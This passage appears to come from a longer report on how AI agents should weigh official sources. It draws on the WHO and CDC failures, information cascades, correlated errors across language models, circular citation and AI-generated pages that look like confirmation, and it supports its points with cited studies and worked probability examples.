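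The WHO and the CDC made opposite mistakes in interpreting a lack of positive evidence. In 2020 the WHO treated a lack of reports of airborne COVID-19 infection as proof that it did not happen. In 2025 the CDC's new page treated the question of whether vaccines cause autism as still open, even though dozens of studies had looked for a link and found none.

### YouTube's rule against contradicting health authorities

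YouTube made deference to the WHO a rule for what people could publish. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said in April 2020 that anything that went against WHO recommendations would violate its policy. The written policy, from May 2020, prohibited medical misinformation that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on COVID-19, including on how it spreads.

As written, the rule could have covered a video by an aerosol physicist who explained that the virus was airborne, whether or not moderators ever removed one. The rule was clearly useful against many other claims. By August 2021, YouTube had taken down more than a million videos for dangerous coronavirus misinformation, such as false cures and assertions that the pandemic was a hoax.

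The rule also gave no good guidance when the authorities disagreed. On April 3, 2020, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the general public. The WHO did not recommend masks for the public in areas with widespread transmission until June 5. For two months, an American who repeated either agency's advice was at odds with the other. That October, the CDC also acknowledged airborne transmission more clearly than the WHO did at the time.

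In 2023 YouTube merged many of its medical rules into a broader policy, and in December 2024 it withdrew its remaining separate COVID-19 rules. Lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee in September 2025 that creators banned under the old rules would have a chance to return.

### Error, delay, capture and conflict

An agent needs different evidence to catch each of these failures. When an official body makes an honest error, people who see the facts firsthand may notice it first, as the choir's members did and as Windows users did when an update deleted their files. An agent can catch these errors by reading reports from outside the institution.

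An outdated official source is different because its information may have been reasonable when the official body published it. The agent then needs to know what has happened since. Sorting sources by date can mislead the agent, because a page the institution revised yesterday might still rest on a review from last year.

In political capture, officials choose a conclusion for reasons other than the evidence, so newer information is no better, and the most recent version may be the worst. An agent that preferred the latest official page, as it should for parking fees and tax deadlines, would have chosen the CDC's page of November 19 over the better one it replaced. A good track record doesn't help much either. The CDC's scientists earned its record on autism, and according to Houry they had no part in the new page, which appeared under the same agency name and web address.

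Conflicts between official bodies can expose the other failures, but ranking the bodies in a fixed order won't resolve them. An agent that ranked the CDC above the WHO would have done better on masks in April 2020 than one with the opposite ranking, but worse on vaccines and autism in November 2025, when the WHO disagreed with the CDC. *Media Monitor (2026)* describes a report by the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines that cites a 2025 WHO review, which found no link between vaccines and autism.

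### Why an agent shouldn't simply override them

Official sources are right far more often than the people who contradict them. In the spring of 2020, the WHO's critics included experts on airborne particles, but also people who blamed COVID-19 on mobile phone masts. An agent that trusted critics in general would have believed both. These three cases are memorable partly because such failures are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often official sources are wrong.

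Even an agent that is good at noticing errors can do harm by acting on its suspicions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official body answers 1,000 disputed yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. An agent that always defers makes 20 errors. A second agent suspects 90 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, which comes to 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones. If it reverses every answer it suspects, it makes 51 errors, because it spoils 49 right answers and misses 2 wrong ones.

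The agent does much better if it follows up a suspicion with a second check, such as reading the underlying studies. If this check is independent of the first and has the same error rates, the agent reverses about 16 wrong answers and two or three right ones, and finishes with about six errors. Asking an expert quoted in the news story that first made the agent suspicious would not count as a second check.

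Models can also be poor judges of medical evidence. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots about vaccines, cancer and other subjects prone to misinformation, and rated about half of the answers somewhat or highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current ones. Still, an agent's own judgment is a good reason to overrule an official source only if the agent is more reliable than that source on the particular question.

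A general suspicion of officials would not have protected an agent from the CDC's new page. The page accused health authorities of ignoring inconvenient studies, and Kennedy has praised AI as a way to "free us from medical tyranny". An agent that tended to side with dissenters might have found the new version more convincing than the old one. To reject this one official page, the agent needed to defer to expert opinion, trusting a large body of research and the many institutions that accepted that research, including foreign health authorities and professional associations.

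### Signs an agent could have detected

In each case, the agent had some warning at the time that the official source might be wrong. Each warning sign also has innocent explanations, so it justifies checking the source more closely but not immediately rejecting it.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A reversal without important new evidence | The CDC's page, compared with the version it replaced | The body is correcting an old mistake |
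| Wording that depends on a political agreement | The footnote to the CDC's headline | Only the form of words was negotiated |
| A public message more certain than the document behind it | The WHO's post and its scientific brief | Public advice has to be short |
| Staff experts left out of the decision | Houry's statement about the CDC, a day later | A former official may be misinformed or resentful |
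| Disagreement between official bodies | The CDC and WHO, on masks and later on autism | They may be advising different populations |
| Different answers to the same question within hours | America.gov | Chance, stored answers or a change of model |

A reversal alone is especially weak evidence that something is wrong with an official source. The WHO's reversal on masks in June 2020 was an improvement, and an institution that never changed its position would be much less trustworthy. The agent should check what prompted the change. A good revision comes with new evidence or an explanation of why the old evidence was misleading, and the scientists responsible for the subject will usually defend it.

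Some of these signs are easy for software to find. An agent can compare a page with an archived copy, read the page's footnotes, and ask a chatbot the same question several times. But it won't do any of this if its designer has told it to stop at the first official answer. It also can't check every parking fee this thoroughly, so it should save the effort for claims that an official body merely reports and that could cause serious harm if wrong.

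An agent could have checked the CDC's page quickly by opening the Danish study of aluminum it cited. The study's main result contradicted the point the page used it to support. The agent could then have told the parent that the CDC had changed its wording, that the research still showed no link, and that the CDC's former chief medical officer said its scientists were not involved.

In March 2020, no such check would have settled whether COVID-19 was airborne. But an agent could have given useful advice without deciding whether the WHO was wrong. As with the software update, how sure it needed to be depended on the stakes. Suppose preventing an infection is worth 100 times the discomfort of a cold room, and opening the windows would prevent one if the virus is airborne. Then the windows should be open if the probability of airborne transmission is above 1 percent. The WHO's post gave good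 reason to think airborne transmission was unlikely, but the choir's experience made it very hard to put the probability as low as 1 percent. An agent could have repeated all the WHO's advice about distance and hand washing, and added that the singers should open the windows or, better, meet outside.

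## How a shared ranking makes errors last

An agent that believes an incorrect official page misleads one user. When thousands of agents defer to the same page, the error becomes harder to remove, because their answers look like confirmation and few of them search for evidence against the page. Schuster and colleagues found that language models largely agree on how to rank sources, so many agents could easily rely on the same page. Two models that economists published in 1992 partly explain the problem by showing how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake.

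### Information cascades

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Common opinion slightly favors A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favors A happens to choose first. The second person sees her go into A and infers that her information favors it. This cancels out his own information, so he follows common opinion and goes into A too. He would have done so whichever restaurant his own information favored, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 eat at A, although their combined information overwhelmingly favored B.

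Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe the same trap, which they call an informational cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. It occurs when a person who has seen what others chose does best to copy them, regardless of her own information.

A version of the update case shows how much a cascade can reduce accuracy. Suppose people decide one after another whether the update is safe, and at the start it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each person has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, such as a trial on her own machine. She can see the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, and she tosses a coin if her evidence is evenly balanced.

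1. The first person follows her own signal.
2. The second follows his signal if it matches her verdict. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts match, the third person adopts them whatever her own signal, and so does everyone after her.
4. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third person starts again as if she were the first.

The first two people are both right with probability $0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.595$ and both wrong with probability $0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195$. Otherwise the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the right answer with probability

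$$\frac{0.595}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.753$$

That is barely better than one person, who is right 70 percent of the time. A majority of 15 people who judged independently would be right about 95 percent of the time.

The third person ignores her signal because two matching verdicts give odds of 0.595/0.195, or 3.05 to 1, while her signal gives only 2.33 to 1. *Steering the Herd* (2025) states more generally that if signals are right with probability $q$, people's choices reveal their signals only while the public belief lies between $1-q$ and $q$. Here the limits are 0.3 and 0.7, and two matching verdicts push the belief to 0.753, where it stays however many people join.

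A thousand matching verdicts in a cascade therefore still give odds of only 3.05 to 1. An agent that read ten of them and treated them as independent would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1.

This mistake also makes the error last. Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behavior is fragile. If one person publishes a contrary trial result with the same 70 percent reliability, the odds fall from 3.05:1 to 1.3:1, and the next person's own signal matters again. But this correction only works if people know how little evidence the cascade contains. An agent that believed the odds were 4,800:1 would need nine such results before its own evidence could affect its verdict.

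### Where agents fit the model

Agents fit the model when they see one another's conclusions but not the reasons for them. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents on a simulated social network, where each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post. The researchers could use measurements of a single agent to predict how far posts would spread, but only if the measurements accounted for how many of the agent's contacts had shared the post, so the agents were responding to popularity. But sharing a post isn't the same as believing it, so the result is only indirect evidence about how false beliefs spread.

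Retrieval agents often lack the private signals that people have in the model. If 15 agents all repeat the maker's page, they can make the same mistake without copying one another. Suppose the page is right 95 percent of the time. The agents are then as accurate as the majority of 15 independent people who are each right about 70 percent of the time, but the agents' errors are harder to discover because all 15 are wrong whenever the page is wrong. Among the people, somebody almost certainly disagrees even when the majority is wrong, since the chance that all 15 are wrong is about one in 70 million.

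Agents can also avoid a cascade by passing on their evidence, which the people in the model can't do. If each person reported her signal as well as her verdict, the fifteenth could count all the signals and be right about 95 percent of the time. An agent that writes "the maker says it is safe, but three users report lost files" lets later readers see what it read and judge for themselves, which they can't do if it writes only "safe".

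*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that later analyses of several experiments found that mistaken human cascades tended to correct themselves. One of these experiments was Music Lab, in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. Listeners could still hear for themselves that a popular song was bad, but an agent that only reads about the update gets no such direct evidence that others were wrong.

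### Errors that models share

Asking several models the same question is a common way to check an answer. It works well only if their errors are independent, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that they weren't. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

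A vote can be less accurate than its best member simply because weaker members outnumber it, so the 87 percent figure is the better evidence of shared errors. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make fewer mistakes but tend to share more of them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

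An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models had answered wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one on each question. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 percent. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models' shared answer was right. Retrieving the same pages gives agents another cause of shared errors.

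### Circular citation

In 2009, somebody added a wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch. The BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors restored the right year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported on the mistake in 2019.

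For eight years, an agent could have found the same wrong date in two well-regarded sources, Wikipedia and the BBC. Following the claim from Wikipedia to the BBC would have made it look better supported. Wikipedia's edit history would have exposed the problem, because it shows that the wrong year was there two years before the BBC article. If the BBC took the date from Wikipedia, its article is not further evidence that the date is right. Ranking sources by type of claim would also have helped, since a watchmaker's records are better evidence of a release date than a news story.

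Other made-up claims have spread further. In 2008, a student added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia as a name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon. The name later appeared in several British newspapers and in books from two university publishers. Such cases don't show how common circular citation is, and they may be unusually mild, because somebody eventually noticed them.

### AI text that looks like confirmation

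Language models can produce this kind of false confirmation much faster than journalists. Suppose a hundred websites have a model write a guide to the update, and every guide repeats the maker's assurance that it is safe. An agent that searches for the update then finds 101 pages with the same assurance. Together they count for the same 19 to 1 as the maker's page alone, because nobody who published the guides tested the update.

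Propaganda gives some idea of the possible scale. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, a group of websites called the Pravda Network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. AI wrote many of the articles.

Chatbots can then repeat the error themselves. In 2025, a false claim appeared online that flight data showed China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Six days later, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether this was true, and six repeated it as fact. The AI company Perplexity's automated account on X also endorsed the claim, writing that "Multiple credible reports confirm" it. Any agent that searched X could then find that post as one more apparent confirmation.

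Researchers disagree about how much the volume of repetition matters. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information, not to deliberate manipulation. On that account, a chatbot cites a bad source mainly when it can't find a better one. More recent chatbots also resist such claims fairly well. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

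None of these figures measures how often an agent mistakes AI-written copies of an official claim for independent support. Such copies could be harder to catch than propaganda because the guides' publishers mean no harm, most of what they repeat is true, and a filter for disreputable sites would be unlikely to exclude them.

### Dissent that nobody retrieves

An error lasts until somebody finds it, and a shared ranking reduces the number of agents that look. If $n$ agents each have a probability $p$ of discovering the error on any given day, independently of one another, the average wait for the first discovery is

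$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^n} \text{ days}$$

As a made-up example, suppose $p$ is one in 1,000. A hundred agents that check for themselves will find the error in about 10 days on average. If 95 of them defer to the official page instead, the other five will take about 200 days.

The other agents must then learn of the discovery, but they can't if the ranking pushes the forum out of their search results. An agent that never sees reports of the maker's mistakes will also keep scoring the maker as reliable.

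A ranking can even stop people from writing such reports. Someone who has lost her photographs might ask her agent whether the update deleted them. If the agent defers to the maker, it may tell her that the maker knows of no such fault and that she probably deleted them herself. She then has no reason to post on the forum, and the next agent finds one fewer complaint. It is hard to measure how often this happens because unwritten complaints leave no record.

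Published reports don't always lead to corrections either. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* describes a 2024 test in which experts rated 51 percent of five models' answers about voting as inaccurate. Two months later, after Proof News published the results, the figure was 52 percent. Meta's Llama 2 still gave instructions for voting by text message, which no American state allows. Those models are now very old, and a report published after a model's training can't correct what it answers from memory.

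### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement of the findings, but copies and citations remain in circulation, and a model trained on the paper keeps whatever it learned from it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 prominent studies that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. They repeated each request 30 times. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the studies fairly high scores.

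The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, since a paper can be retracted for misconduct and still contain true statements. The test also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a current agent with web search would rely on a retracted paper.

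Such an agent can check for retractions in a free database published by Crossref, the organization that registers most journal articles. It also needs to check the papers that its source cites, because a later article that cited the *Cureus* paper for bixonimania would have no retraction notice of its own.

### Lock-in between models and users

Users can become part of the loop too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI advisor and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. In each round, every person makes a new measurement and tells the AI her updated belief. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes her own belief, so she counts her earlier measurements twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone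 else.

Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. One unit of confidence in the AI's announcement adds $\lambda_2$ to each person's confidence, and the AI then takes back $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ from each of them. The group locks in a false estimate if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

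With 100 people, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors from the early rounds outweigh everything people learn later. In simulations, the estimates approached the truth when the left-hand side was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

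"Wrong" here means only that the estimate never reaches the exact truth, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows, which makes the threshold harder to cross. Fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere would also work against lock-in.

The researchers next had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano hold opinions on contested subjects and consult a supposed expert, which was another copy of the model that only summarized the group's own views. On one question, about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the agents began in two camps and held nearly identical opinions after 200 rounds. This shows that the agents converged, but not that they were wrong, because the question has no agreed answer.

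Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after OpenAI released new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. A feedback loop could explain the drops, but they could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or tasks.

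A software maker could create a similar loop without any AI. If its assurance that an update is safe persuades users to blame themselves for lost files, complaints will fall, and the maker may take that as further proof of safety.

### When one correction reaches everyone

A shared source also has an advantage, because its owner can correct it once for everyone. If every agent reads the maker's page about the update, one edit is enough, whereas somebody would have to persuade a hundred publishers to fix separate mistakes on a hundred websites.

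Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested whether corrections reach chatbots. It asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles debunking them. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots that had been wrong gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact, which suggests that the correction helped. But two Gemini models remained wrong, and Grok fixed one error and introduced another.

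A single correction can work only if the agent finds it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how models performed on claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance across PolitiFact's verdicts, the best setup scored 0.90 when researchers supplied summaries of those fact-checks and 0.27 when they didn't. The summaries contained the verdicts, so the higher score shows that the model could use a correction it was given, not that it could judge the claims itself.

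The agent must also check the current page instead of relying on its memory or a saved summary. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a later project that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a policy change. The advantage also disappears if agents don't consult the shared source. The Open Data Institute (ODI) reports that chatbots don't reliably prioritize official government information unless developers configure them to. One model told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that isn't available there.

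Software can even turn a correction into support for the error. In 2024, Full Fact found that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was giving false answers and naming Full Fact as the source. Alexa had apparently read out the claim at the top of each fact-check instead of the verdict below it. Amazon fixed the answers Full Fact had reported, but *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (Full Fact, 2024) describes the same problem with other organizations' fact-checks later the same month.

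Above all, whoever controls the source must find out about the error and want to correct it. Microsoft withdrew its Windows update within days because users' complaints reached it. But central control also let the CDC's leaders replace an accurate page on vaccines with a misleading one. A designer who relies on a central source to correct errors for everyone therefore accepts the risk that it can also mislead everyone.

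Even if the maker promptly and honestly changes its page to warn against the update, the hundred AI-written guides will still describe it as safe, and an agent that counts pages will conclude that it is. If the agent has instead traced the guides to the maker's old assurance, it will see that they no longer have any support.
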